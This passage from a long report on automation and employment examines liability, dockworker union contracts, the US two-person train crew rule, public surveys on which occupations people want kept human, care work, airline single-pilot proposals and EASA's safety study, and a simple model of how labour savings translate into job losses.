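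Most liability falls on firms, and a firm can take responsibility for a machine without employing anyone to work alongside it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling gave Air Canada a reason to improve its chatbot, but did not require it to have staff answer customers' questions instead.

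Under the break-even rule, liability raises the cost of extra errors, so firms keep people checking the machine's work for longer. Liability keeps a person in the work permanently only if the law requires a human who can be punished.

### Union contracts

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024 and did not agree to terms on automation until January. The resulting contract runs until September 2030 and covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

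Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* describes a deal that bars employers from installing equipment "devoid of human interaction". Employers need the union's consent to any new technology, and if the two sides can't agree, the question goes to arbitration. Employers also have to add one job for each semi-automated crane.

Semi-automated cranes do part of each movement by themselves. A worker lifts and places the containers by video link and can look after several cranes at once, whereas an ordinary crane needs at least one operator of its own. For example, a terminal with 12 ordinary cranes and two operators per crane would need 24 operators.

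| Terminal | Operators | Jobs added under the contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ordinary cranes | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 12 semi-automated cranes, four per operator | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 24 semi-automated cranes, four per operator | 6 | 24 | 30 |

The contract reduces the job loss in the second row, and more traffic reverses it in the third. The work also changes. At a terminal in New Jersey, the people in the added jobs will maintain the cranes instead of operating them, so the union can maintain its membership while individual crane operators have to learn another trade.

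The employers say the third row is the realistic one. In *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), USMX, the port employers' group, describes a terminal where volume nearly doubled and hours worked rose equally after it installed such cranes. In Norfolk, Virginia, which also uses them, union membership grew by 17 percent between 2018 and 2023, to nearly 3,400, according to India Seatrade News. But these ports grew, and some of their containers may have come from other ports, where dockworkers would have lost the work.

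A contract also binds only the parties that sign it. The operator of Norfolk's terminal installed automated cranes without the union consultation the contract required. The union sued the Virginia Port Authority. According to World Port Development (2026), the authority replied that it was not the employer and did not have to recognise the contract. A judge dismissed the case in February 2026, mainly on technical grounds, so the union can file it again (FreightWaves, *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*).

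Dockworkers have tried to keep machines out or have people staff them. Hollywood's screenwriters have bargained for protections from AI too, but they are also trying to get paid when their scripts are used to train it. Their contract for 2026 to 2030 keeps the protections they won in 2023 and, as Screen Daily reports, requires studios to notify the Writers Guild when they license scripts for training generative AI. The guild can then ask to discuss payment.

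### What happens when a protection ends

The FRA proposed a crew rule in 2016, withdrew it in 2019 under the first Trump administration, and revived it in 2022 under Biden. With the withdrawal, the agency also tried to stop states from requiring two-person crews, but a court threw that out in 2021. A future administration could repeal the current rule, though it would have to give a court good reasons. In July 2026, legislators were already asking the FRA not to rescind another protection, the certification requirements for dispatch and signal work, according to Progressive Railroading's *Legislators ask FRA not to rescind dispatch, signaling certification requirements*.

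Unions can also give up protections. The West Coast dockworkers' union accepted fully automated machinery in its 2008 contract, and driverless vehicles now move containers in the Port of Long Beach. West Coast dockworkers mostly have better pay and pensions than those on the East Coast, so they didn't do badly overall.

A rule that delays job losses for years can make them more sudden when it ends. Suppose better technology would let a railroad do without 5 percent of its remaining conductors each year. Without a rule, the railroad could probably make most of these cuts by not replacing retirees. If a rule blocks the cuts for ten years and then lapses, about 40 percent of the conductors become surplus at once, since 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.6. But those conductors have had ten more years of wages, and young people who saw the change coming have had time to choose other work. Which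 effect matters more depends on whether anyone expected the rule to end.

### Distrust of the machine and objection on principle

Some people object to a machine because they think it does the job badly, and they will probably accept it once it improves, as lift passengers eventually did. Others think a person should do the job however well the machine does it. In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) tried to measure how much resistance to AI is of each kind.

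Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey covering 940 occupations. The 2,357 participants were American adults chosen to match the population's make-up. Each rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it is now, and then for an imagined AI that does the job better than people and costs less. They also answered questions that placed each occupation on a scale of moral repugnance from 1 to 7.

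With current AI, the public supported automating 30 percent of the occupations studied, and support rose to 58 percent if AI became better and cheaper. People still resisted automating the other 42 percent, and they found automation morally repugnant in 12 percent of all the occupations, regardless of what AI could do.

| Occupation | Repugnance of using AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| File clerks | 2.17 |
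| Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Clergy | 5.91 |

Gupta and Kumar put judges among the occupations most exposed to AI agents. If both studies are right, machines could be capable of much of a judge's work, but the public would not accept their rulings.

For about 30 percent of the occupations, public attitudes to automation fall between acceptance and repugnance. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) gives nuclear reactor operators, sports physicians and bakers as examples. Participants may mildly prefer a human baker, or they may doubt that a machine could run a reactor better than a trained operator. If they are mostly doubtful, that doubt will fade once machines do the work well, and the share of occupations protected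 by public opinion will fall towards 12 percent.

The 12 percent is a share of occupations, so it doesn't measure how many jobs people want to reserve for humans. An occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with a million. The classification of any single occupation is also uncertain. The study collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. If exactly half of Americans would accept a machine in some job, a sample of 25 could easily put the share at 40 or 60 percent. The overall shares are much more reliable because such errors mostly cancel out.

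Principled objectors may also be spread more widely than the 12 percent suggests. In the two studies in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose the four uses of AI examined, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if AI proved beneficial. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's result, which describes the public's overall view of each occupation and so does not show the minority who object to AI everywhere. A determined minority may be enough to get a rule passed, since people who write to regulators tend to be those who care most.

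### What people do when they have the choice

Surveys can misjudge resistance to automation in either direction, because respondents don't have to act on their answers. Riley himself warned that surveys may understate resistance, since it is easy to be relaxed about automation hypothetically and people may be less comfortable when it happens. The survey did not ask participants about their own occupations. Surveys could just as plausibly overstate resistance, because someone who tells an interviewer that machines should not do a job may still use a machine when it is cheaper or quicker.

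Driverless taxis suggest that people will use automated services despite public reservations about them. Participants in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) rated a car driving with no human aboard only a little more acceptable than relying on an AI psychologist for mental health support. Yet Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, which shows that a company can build a large business before most people accept the technology. It doesn't show that most people have changed their minds, because the riders are a self-selected group in a few cities.

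The best evidence from purchases suggests that customers buy less from a machine when they know it is one. In 2019, the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and three co-authors published an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a person. When customers weren't told they were talking to a machine, the chatbot sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed what it was at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 percent.

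The chatbot that made the disclosure was just as capable, so the drop came from customers' reaction to learning that it was a machine. They may have objected on principle, or they may have assumed that machines were useless, an assumption that was reasonable at the time and may have faded since. The experiment also suggests that disclosure laws could protect jobs without banning anything, because some customers will hang up if a firm has to tell them they are talking to a machine.

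Workers can also hold back from using AI because they worry about how it makes them look. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They could win a longer contract by impressing an evaluator. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often to look competent, and their accuracy fell. This reluctance could vanish quickly once managers start to reward people for using AI, so it is a weaker protection for jobs than customers' dislike of automation.

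### Care work

Arntz and colleagues expected nursing and elderly care to keep needing many workers, because people would pay more for a human carer than for a robot. The surveys support part of this reasoning, that people prefer human carers. Childcare work had the second-highest of Friis and Riley's repugnance scores. In the study of acceptable uses, a robot that keeps an elderly parent company and helps with washing rated about as low for acceptability as letting AI hire people without human review.

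Few families have had to choose between a human carer and a robot, so it is harder to say whether they will pay more for the human. Suppose a human carer costs $30 an hour, an adequate robot costs $10, and a parent needs 20 hours of care a week. Choosing the human costs the family an extra $400 a week, or $20,800 a year. If the robot's price falls to $2 an hour, the extra cost rises to $29,120 a year. Many people who are appalled by the idea of a robot carer could not afford that. Rich families would keep human carers and others would not, so the job would survive but employ fewer people.

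Families often don't pay the full cost of care. Where a government programme or an insurer pays, its officials decide whether a human carer is worth the extra cost, and they are not spending their own money or choosing care for their own parents. Voters who object to automated care on principle could require them to pay for human carers. The public preference would then be a staffing rule, which could be repealed.

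Preferences may also differ between the tasks in a carer's job. The survey question combined companionship with personal hygiene, but some people might rather have a machine help them in the bathroom and a person sit with them afterwards. If families and agencies divide the work like that, the carer keeps the part people value most and each client needs fewer of her hours. The population is ageing, so there may be enough new clients to fill the hours this frees.

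### Does the public benefit, or do the workers?

Supporters of the two-person crew rule argue that it prevents rare disasters. A conductor can notice the engineer's mistakes and help after an accident, and the FRA identified eight safety functions of a conductor that the railroads' collision-prevention system does not perform. One former engineer testified that his conductor had saved a small child on the track by running out onto the nose of the locomotive and waving, after the horn and bell had failed.

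The agency had no statistics showing that two-person train crews are safer than one-person crews. The two judges in the majority thought it did not need any, and quoted an earlier decision: "An agency need not suffer the flood before building the levee." That is a fair point about rare events such as train crashes, because a regulator who waits for proof may have to wait until crashes happen.

Judge Elizabeth Branch, who dissented, answered that the FRA could not name any accident caused by having one person on a train instead of two. In 2019 the agency itself concluded that the Quebec disaster happened because the engineer broke the rules, and that a crew requirement would get in the way of automation that reduces human error. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* adds that one-person crews have been running safely. The railroads have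 their own interest in the matter, and their trade association hired the consulting firm whose study found no concrete evidence for two-person crews.

Branch's better argument is about cost. In 2016 the FRA estimated that its proposal would cost up to $27.7 million over ten years, including the wages of extra crew members. In 2024 it estimated $6.6 million and left those wages out, because the big railroads already ran two-person crews. The majority accepted this, partly because the agency might approve one-person crews on request, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. But if railroads would never have cut the second person, the rule protects no jobs and prevents no accidents. If they would have, the FRA should have counted the wages as a cost and argued that the safety was worth the money.

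The dockworkers' contract protects the people who do the work now. Nobody presents it mainly as a safety measure, so it doesn't raise this problem. Its critics say it protects them at everyone else's expense. Fortune (2025) reports the employers' complaint that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. Spencer (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, accuses the ILA's president, Harold Daggett, of threatening the world economy by calling for strikes at ports everywhere against companies that automate.

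The union argues that workers should share in the gains when machines replace them. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid dockworkers a royalty on each ton of container cargo to make up for the work that containers eliminated. At busy ports, the new contract could add tens of thousands of dollars a year to each worker's royalties. Royalties are easier to defend than a ban on the machines because they compensate the workers who lose out and still allow automation.

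Few workers could get such a deal, though, because most, such as bookkeeping clerks, can't stop a country's trade by walking out as dockworkers can. Public sympathy doesn't correct the imbalance. Friis and Riley found that the occupations people want to shield from AI tend to be better paid and employ disproportionately many white workers and women. File clerks have no strong union, and their repugnance score, the lowest in the table above, indicates little public objection to automating their work.

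A practical test of such a rule is whether an employer can get an exemption by proving that the machine is as safe. The crew rule formally allows this. The case that the rule protects the public will be stronger if the FRA grants well-supported requests to run one-person trains. Rejecting them all regardless of the evidence would suggest the railroads were right that the rule is about jobs.

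## Airline pilots: a highly automated job that still exists

Airlines work under a staffing rule like the one for freight trains, although airliners need far less control from their crews. The autopilot usually flies the plane from soon after take-off until shortly before landing, and it can also land the plane at suitably equipped airports. Airlines still put two pilots in every cockpit, and three or four on the longest flights.

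### What the machines fly and what the pilots do

| Part of the work | What machines do on modern airliners | What pilots still do |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Control engine power | Steer, and decide whether to stop or go |
| Cruise, the long level part of the flight | Hold height, speed and course | Watch for errors, talk to controllers |
| Landing | Land automatically at equipped airports, for example in fog | Land by hand on most flights, or break off and try again |
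| Faults | Detect many of them and display the checklist | Work through the checklist and decide where to land |
| Storms | Show them on radar | Choose a way round or another airport |

On a calm flight, the pilots mostly monitor. Monitoring is harder when something goes wrong without setting off an alarm. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the example of false GPS signals, which can make an aircraft display a believable but wrong position. Noticing the error depends on the pilots' training, experience and alertness. The captain also commands the flight. If a passenger collapses over the Atlantic, the captain has to weigh the patient's condition against the weather at nearby airports and the remaining fuel, and is responsible for the decision.

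Airbus has shown that machines could do more of the flying. In its ATTOL project, which ended in June 2020, an A350-1000 long-haul jet taxied, took off and landed by itself using cameras and image-recognition software. Ordinary automatic landings rely on radio signals from the ground, and airliners don't normally take off automatically. Airbus made more than 500 flights for the project but used about 450 of them only to collect video. Six flights tested the autonomous functions, with five take-offs and landings each and test pilots on board.

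Thirty automatic take-offs show that the manoeuvre is possible, but they are too few to show that it is safe. A system that failed one time in ten would still have about a 4 percent chance of completing all thirty without a failure. In later tests, according to AviTrader, Airbus systems also helped to land and taxi an aircraft and handled the simulated incapacitation of a crew member. *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) still describes automatic taxiing and take-off as research, with two pilots in the cockpit.

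Frey and Osborne gave airline pilots an 18 percent probability of automation and commercial pilots 55 percent. Commercial pilots fly aircraft such as charter planes, crop sprayers and rescue helicopters. Both scores are below the 70 percent cut-off, so no pilots count towards the 47 percent. The order looks wrong if the scores measure how automated the work already is, since an airliner can do far more by itself than a crop sprayer. The commercial pilots' higher score could still prove right, because many of their aircraft need only one pilot, and a drone can take aerial photographs or spray a field.

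### How many pilots automation can remove

Two kinds of rule determine how many pilots an airline needs. The first sets the number at the controls, which in the European Union is two for any commercial jet and for any other commercial plane with more than nine passenger seats. The second limits working hours. American rules let a crew of two fly for up to eight or nine hours, depending on when they start. A crew of three can fly for up to 13 hours and a crew of four for up to 17, because the pilots take turns resting.

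Suppose the autopilot does 90 percent of the flying on an 11-hour flight. That leaves 66 minutes of flying by hand, but the rules still require two pilots at the controls for all 11 hours and a third so that they can rest. An office with less work can manage with fewer clerks, but an airline can't cut its crew when the autopilot does more of the flying, because the law sets a minimum number of pilots.

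Manufacturers have therefore proposed changing the rules to allow what regulators call extended minimum-crew operations. Both pilots would be at the controls for take-off, climb, descent and landing, but during the cruise they would take turns flying alone while the other slept. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*, explains that a crew of two could then make longer flights. An 11-hour flight might need two pilots instead of three.

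An airline might operate 40 long-haul flights a day, each lasting 11 hours with three pilots, and 400 short flights a day with two pilots each. If a long-haul pilot makes 73 flights a year and a short-haul pilot makes 365, the airline needs 200 pilots to fill one seat on every long-haul flight and 400 to fill one on every short flight.

| Rules | Long-haul pilots | Short-haul pilots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
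| Two pilots always at the controls | 600 | 800 | 1,400 |
| One pilot allowed in the cruise, same limits on hours | 600 | 800 | 1,400 |
| One pilot allowed in the cruise, longer hours for crews of two | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| As above, and one pilot on short flights | 400 | 400 | 800 |

Letting one pilot fly the cruise alone saves airlines nothing unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' hours. Rutten and colleagues found no sign that European regulators plan to do so, so they expect no economic benefit from one-pilot cruise at present. The pilots would get more chances to rest, but the airline would still need a third pilot for the 11-hour flight.

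If regulators did change both rules, the airline could do without 200 pilots, a third of its long-haul pilots but only a seventh of all its pilots. Short flights would still need both pilots for take-off and landing. Flying short routes with one pilot from start to finish would require 400 fewer pilots, but it would also need a more capable aircraft and perhaps helpers on the ground. If one ground pilot looked after four planes, the airline would need 100 of them, reducing the net cut on short flights to 300 people, and with one ground pilot for each plane there would be no net cut.

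Growth in flights could also offset the reduction in pilots. With 60 long-haul flights a day instead of 40, crews of two would need 600 pilots, as many as before. At 4 percent growth a year, flights would rise from 40 to 60 a day in a little over ten years.

### What an airline would save

The median airline pilot in the United States earned about $226,600 a year as of May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If the imagined airline pays $300,000 a year for each pilot, including benefits and training, doing without the third pilot saves about $4,100 a flight, or $14 a ticket with 300 passengers on board. The whole airline saves $60 million a year.

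The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that pilotless planes could save the airline industry about $35 billion a year, less than 5 percent of its revenue at the time. Flying with one pilot during cruise would save only part of the $35 billion. Rutten and colleagues weigh the saving against the cost of new systems to detect when a pilot is incapacitated, keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot takes over, limit the workload of a pilot flying alone and bring the returning pilot up to date. Airlines would also have to write new procedures and train their crews.

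Under the break-even rule, the airline also has to count the cost of extra errors. If a crash costs it $1 billion, one extra crash in about 243,000 flights would cancel the saving from dropping the third pilot. Airliners have a fatal accident only once in several million flights, so the airline could come out ahead even if the smaller crew made fatal accidents many times more common. But if lost customers raised the total cost of a crash to $10 billion, one extra crash in 2.4 million flights would cancel the saving. An airline's accounts are a poor guide to acceptable risk, however, and regulators want proof that a smaller crew would be as safe as the present one.

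### The European study

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) looked for that proof after manufacturers approached it about flying with smaller crews. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study, working with the German Aerospace Centre and the consulting firm Deep Blue, and the results came out in June 2025.

The researchers listed situations a crew may face, such as an engine failure, smoke, a change of course or a sick passenger. For each one, they compared two pilots at the controls with one pilot flying while the other slept. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a survey of European pilots and two experiments in realistic flight simulators. They used an A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and waking up, and an A350 simulator to study faults and emergencies. In the experiments, one pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes, including 15 minutes to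 wake up properly.

Pilots sometimes become unable to fly. Rutten and colleagues cite FAA figures showing 51 such cases on scheduled US airline flights in the 1980s. In every case, the other pilot landed the aircraft safely. There were 32 cases on charter and other on-demand flights, in which 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot.

Pilots rarely collapse. In the survey, they reported noticing subtler problems in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which is more than once a year for someone who flies 800 hours a year. The survey didn't define "subtle", and the count probably includes ordinary tiredness, so it doesn't measure how often flights were in danger. But it does show how much pilots informally watch each other. In a simulator study from 1971, the other pilot took a minute and a half on average to notice a subtle incapacity. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument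 that could detect the full range of problems a colleague would see, such as sweating, odd remarks or closing eyes. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but might miss the subtle cases, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

Fatigue was the most common problem in the survey. In the simulator, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot stretch, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. They also said they were bored.

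A second pilot woken for an emergency will be groggy and think badly at first, a state called sleep inertia that can last up to 35 minutes. Under the experimental procedure, the woken pilot was not supposed to touch the controls or join in decisions for 15 minutes. Most participants found this hard to obey, especially when the woken pilot was the captain. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, both pilots have 15 to 30 seconds to put on oxygen masks before they can no longer think clearly, and the sleeping pilot has to wake up within that time.

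Pilots also catch each other's mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the second pilot came back. People have trouble noticing their own mistakes, and Rutten and colleagues found no system that could replace this cross-checking in every situation.

A more ordinary problem is that a pilot flying alone has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours on average.

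Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that one-pilot cruise is as safe as having two pilots at the controls. They did not find that it is dangerous, and some of the simulator results were reassuring. Crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, and pilots rated their workload during the one-pilot stretch as comfortable or lower. But few people took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started. The manufacturers also gave the researchers few details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could assess only today's cockpits. A cockpit designed for one-pilot cruise might do better.

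Flying the whole way with one pilot is much further off. According to the companion report, the aircraft would have to detect that its pilot was incapacitated, almost at once when near the ground, and then choose an airport and land by itself. In practice it would have to be able to fly without a pilot. The pilot would be on board to make unforeseen decisions, suddenly and after hours of inactivity. The report cites a rate of 0.45 medical incapacities per 10 million flight hours, or 45 per billion. If regulators hold single-pilot airliners to one catastrophe per billion hours, the automatic systems must save the aircraft in at least 44 of those 45 cases, even if nothing else causes a catastrophe.

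A pilot on the ground could help, but the radio link would have to be reliable and secure against attackers. Ground pilots watching several flights for hours would also get bored.

### A permission withdrawn

Some small jets, such as the Honda HA-420 and the Cessna Citation 525, are already certified to fly with one pilot. From 1984, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, also granted exemptions that let a single pilot fly larger, older Citations that otherwise require two. On September 28, 2026, the FAA announced in its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) that it would stop granting these exemptions and cancel those in force. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, puts the number of jets affected at about 1,250.

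The training companies that held the exemptions had often broken the conditions. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training in devices the conditions didn't allow and falsified records of pilots' tests. The FAA cancelled or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 out of 14 holders in one group. It also objected that each company trained pilots and signed their logbooks but had no part in their later flights, so a pilot might not know that an exemption had ended.

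The agency also pointed to accidents. In May 2025, a Citation flown by one pilot crashed, killing all six people on board and injuring eight on the ground. Six months earlier, an examiner employed by an exemption holder had tested the pilot improperly. The cause of the crash is still under investigation. Over 18 years, larger Citations flown by one pilot had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as smaller Citations flown by one pilot.

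That comparison is weak evidence about crew size because both groups had a crew of one. The difference could come from the aircraft's age, the pilots' training or how much each jet flies. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports a more relevant comparison, which FAA head Bryan Bedford made in October. He said the accident record of single-pilot Citations flown under the exemption was more than twice that of two-pilot operations. Pilots who fly alone may differ from those who fly in pairs, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second pilot.

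Business aviation groups complained that the FAA was punishing careful operators along with careless ones. They suggested that single pilots could fly these jets again with approved modifications and extra training. Bedford agreed to keep talking and said the modification route might give more clarity.

In 1984 the FAA granted the first exemption partly because no data specifically showed that one pilot was less safe, whereas the researchers working for EASA asked for evidence that one pilot was equally safe and didn't find it. When there is little data, a regulator is more likely to allow smaller crews if it requires evidence of harm than if it requires evidence of equal safety. The Citation case is also a rare example of a rule change creating a job without a change in technology, because an owner who used to fly one of these jets alone now has to find a second pilot or leave it on the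 ground.

### Where EASA and Airbus stand in late 2026

EASA has moved its work on advanced cockpit technology to flights with two pilots. It still mentions a future "smart cockpit" that would monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, which it says might one day allow new kinds of operation. But the technology must first be shown to improve safety in normal two-pilot flying.

This makes the investment harder to justify, because airlines have to buy the new systems while manufacturers collect the evidence, without saving any pilots' pay. Safer flights are still worth paying for, and Airbus is selling the systems on that basis. One aim of Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), published in February, is to bring crew assistance in the older A320, A330 and A380 families up to the level of the A350. If systems like these work well, they will make flights with two pilots safer, and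 their record could later become the best argument for allowing flights with only one.

In November 2025, EASA proposed the first rules for cockpit software that uses AI, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to public comments by September 2026, and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. One system shown at the agency's conference that month helps crews compare options and spot uncertainty when making decisions. Its maker says the pilot still makes the decision.

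Even if EASA agreed, one-pilot cruise would still need approval from the International Civil Aviation Organization (the UN agency for air travel), individual airlines and their pilots' unions, according to AviTrader.

### The unions, the manufacturers and the passengers

Pilots' unions argue that a second pilot is the aircraft's main backup. One pilot flies while the other monitors, and either can take over. They also argue that first officers, the junior pilots, learn to be captains by flying with one. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which includes unions of cabin crew, ground staff and engineers, joined the pilots' campaign. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Jason Ambrosi, president of the largest American pilots' union, says that passengers "didn't sign up" to lose the second pilot.

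The campaign is also openly about jobs. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* warns, "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower." The unions therefore have a reason to overstate the danger, but the researchers working for EASA, who don't share that interest, found the same main hazards. The campaign goes beyond the evidence when it claims that research shows the risks outweigh any economic benefit, because the European researchers didn't compare the two. The international pilots' federation was more careful, calling the study "not a final verdict" in a statement reprinted in aviationline.ng's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

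The manufacturers reply that the second pilot would still be on board and that the aircraft would compensate for that pilot's absence from the controls. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus said such an aircraft should, among other things, cope with a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, make faults easier to manage and allow a safe toilet break. AviTrader reports that Boiardi, an EASA manager, considered the A350, and potentially Boeing's 787 and 777X, suitable for one-pilot cruise because they exceed the minimum safety standards.

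In *RCO Update*, written for the American pilots' union, Francis (2025) notes that supporters of smaller crews also present them as a remedy for fatigue. This argument has some merit. European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, so one-pilot cruise would extend an existing practice. Pilots also need more sleep than they get. In *Fatigue des pilotes européens, l’alerte des cockpits*, Brémont (2026) reports a survey of nearly 7,200 European pilots in which almost three quarters said they had briefly fallen asleep in the cockpit within the previous four weeks.

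The same survey is a reason not to leave a tired pilot alone for two and a half hours. A pilot who nods off today has a colleague in the next seat. Experiments could show whether longer sleep would make up for losing that colleague, but Rutten and colleagues say their study couldn't determine whether pilots would end up better rested.

Passengers say they are wary of flying with fewer pilots or none. In the survey that UBS published with its 2017 estimate, 54 percent of about 8,000 people said they were unlikely to take a flight without a pilot, and 17 percent said they were likely to. The ITF says travellers overwhelmingly want two pilots, but its campaign page cites no poll. Passengers who would refuse a plane with nobody in the cockpit might still accept one whose second pilot is asleep behind it. Those on long flights already travel with resting pilots and seldom know how many are on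 board. Public resistance would probably matter most after an accident, when voters and journalists would ask why only one pilot was at the controls.

### The third seat

Automation has already removed people from the cockpit. Early long-distance airliners carried radio operators and navigators, and until the 1980s many large jets also had a flight engineer, who managed the fuel, engines, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure.

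From the late 1940s, American rules required a flight engineer on every airliner above 80,000 pounds. In the mid-1960s the FAA replaced the weight limit with a test of whether the crew could handle the workload, and Boeing designed its 737 for two pilots. The pilots' union fought for a third crew member for years. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two were enough for the new generation of jets, and the Boeing 767 entered service with two pilots the following year. Boeing's new version of the 747, introduced in 1989, also needed a crew of two, while earlier versions had needed three.

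Frey and Osborne's 18 percent score is for the category "airline pilots, copilots, and flight engineers". It therefore includes flight engineers, an occupation that machines had already nearly eliminated.

The engineer's work was easier to separate from the rest. Most of it was watching gauges and adjusting systems according to fixed procedures. Computers could do much of that, screens could show the pilots only what needed their attention, and the pilots took over what remained. The engineer's job was a weak bundle in Garicano's sense. The second pilot is harder to replace because their most valuable task is to watch the first, and a machine would need to understand a wide range of human mistakes to do that.

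Removing the flight engineer also left a backup, because either remaining pilot could land if the other fell ill. With only one pilot, nobody could take over. One-pilot cruise is somewhere in between, because the second pilot is on board but asleep.

The earlier case for smaller crews also had better evidence. By 1981, regulators could look at well over ten years of results from two-pilot crews in smaller jets. No airline has a comparable record with one pilot in a large jet. The nearest equivalent is the Citation, and the FAA withdrew permission because of its record.

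Flight engineers had the support of a union and, for a time, the law, but neither saved the job once two-pilot jets had proved safe. The same could happen to pilots. Rutten and colleagues note that the European certification standard for large aircraft requires a crew big enough to handle the workload, without fixing its size. The minimum of two comes from a separate operating rule. If EASA dropped that rule, a manufacturer could in principle win approval for a single-pilot aircraft by proving that one pilot can safely do the work.

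### Demand for pilots

The United States has roughly 150,000 airline and commercial pilots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that their number would grow by 4 percent from 2024 to 2034, about as fast as employment overall, with around 18,200 openings a year. That growth adds only about 600 jobs a year, so nearly all of the openings come from pilots who retire or leave the occupation. American airline pilots have to retire at 65, so much of this demand is easy to predict.

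Boeing forecast in 2025 that the world's airlines would need 660,000 new pilots over the next twenty years. Airbus expects demand for 2.44 million new aviation professionals, including pilots, technicians and cabin crew, according to Halldale's *Revealed at EATS* (2026). Both companies sell aircraft, so they have an interest in predicting growth. Their forecasts would also be too high if regulators allowed smaller crews within that time.

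Such a change would probably affect people seeking pilot jobs before it affected working pilots. In the imagined airline, one-pilot cruise with longer hours would make 200 of 1,400 pilots unnecessary. If 50 of its pilots retire each year, the airline could cut those 200 jobs in four years without dismissing anyone, but it would hire no pilots during that time unless its traffic grew.

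## How saved labour does or does not become unemployment

A firm that needs less labour for each unit of output can keep all its workers if it sells enough more. For example, an accounting office whose software takes over 30 percent of its ten clerks' hours can keep all ten if lower prices bring in enough new clients. Otherwise, up to three clerks have to look for work elsewhere, and their effect on the unemployment rate depends on how long they take to find it.

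### The effect on one industry

What happens to the clerks depends mainly on the share of labour saved, θ, and the demand elasticity, ε. In this office, θ is 0.3. The elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Suppose labour is the firm's only cost and competition forces it to pass all its savings on to clients.

1. A set of accounts takes 1−θ times as much labour as before, so its price falls in the same proportion, from $100 to $70.
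2. Clients buy (1−θ)^(−ε) times as many sets.
3. Employment is the number of sets times the labour in each, so it changes by the factor (1−θ)^(1−ε).

When the elasticity is 1, clients spend the same total on accounts as before, which pays for the same number of clerks. The middle column of the table shows the result for other elasticities.

| Demand elasticity | Change in employment if labour is the only cost | Change in employment if labour is 40 percent of costs |
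|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16 percent | −25 percent |
| 1 | 0 | −20 percent |
| 1.5 | +20 percent | −15 percent |
| 2.8 | +90 percent | 0 |

Most firms also pay for rent, materials and equipment, so the right-hand column is closer to their situation. If wages make up 40 percent of costs, saving 30 percent of the labour lowers total costs by 12 percent. The price falls only to $88, so fewer new clients come, and the elasticity of demand would have to be at least about 2.8 for the firm to keep all its clerks.

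Profits weaken the effect in the same way. If labour is the only cost but the firm passes on just half of its savings to customers, the price falls to $85. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by 11 percent instead of rising by 20 percent.

Software that barely pays for itself is the worst case for workers. In the break-even example, the invoice software cut the clerk's time from six minutes to two, but the total cost per invoice fell only from $4.00 to $3.93. To keep every clerk busy, the firm would have to process three times as many invoices after a price cut of less than 2 percent, which would take an elasticity of demand above 60. Software that saved the same four minutes and made fewer mistakes would put no more clerks out of work and would leave a larger saving to pass on to customers.

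### Cloth, steel and cars

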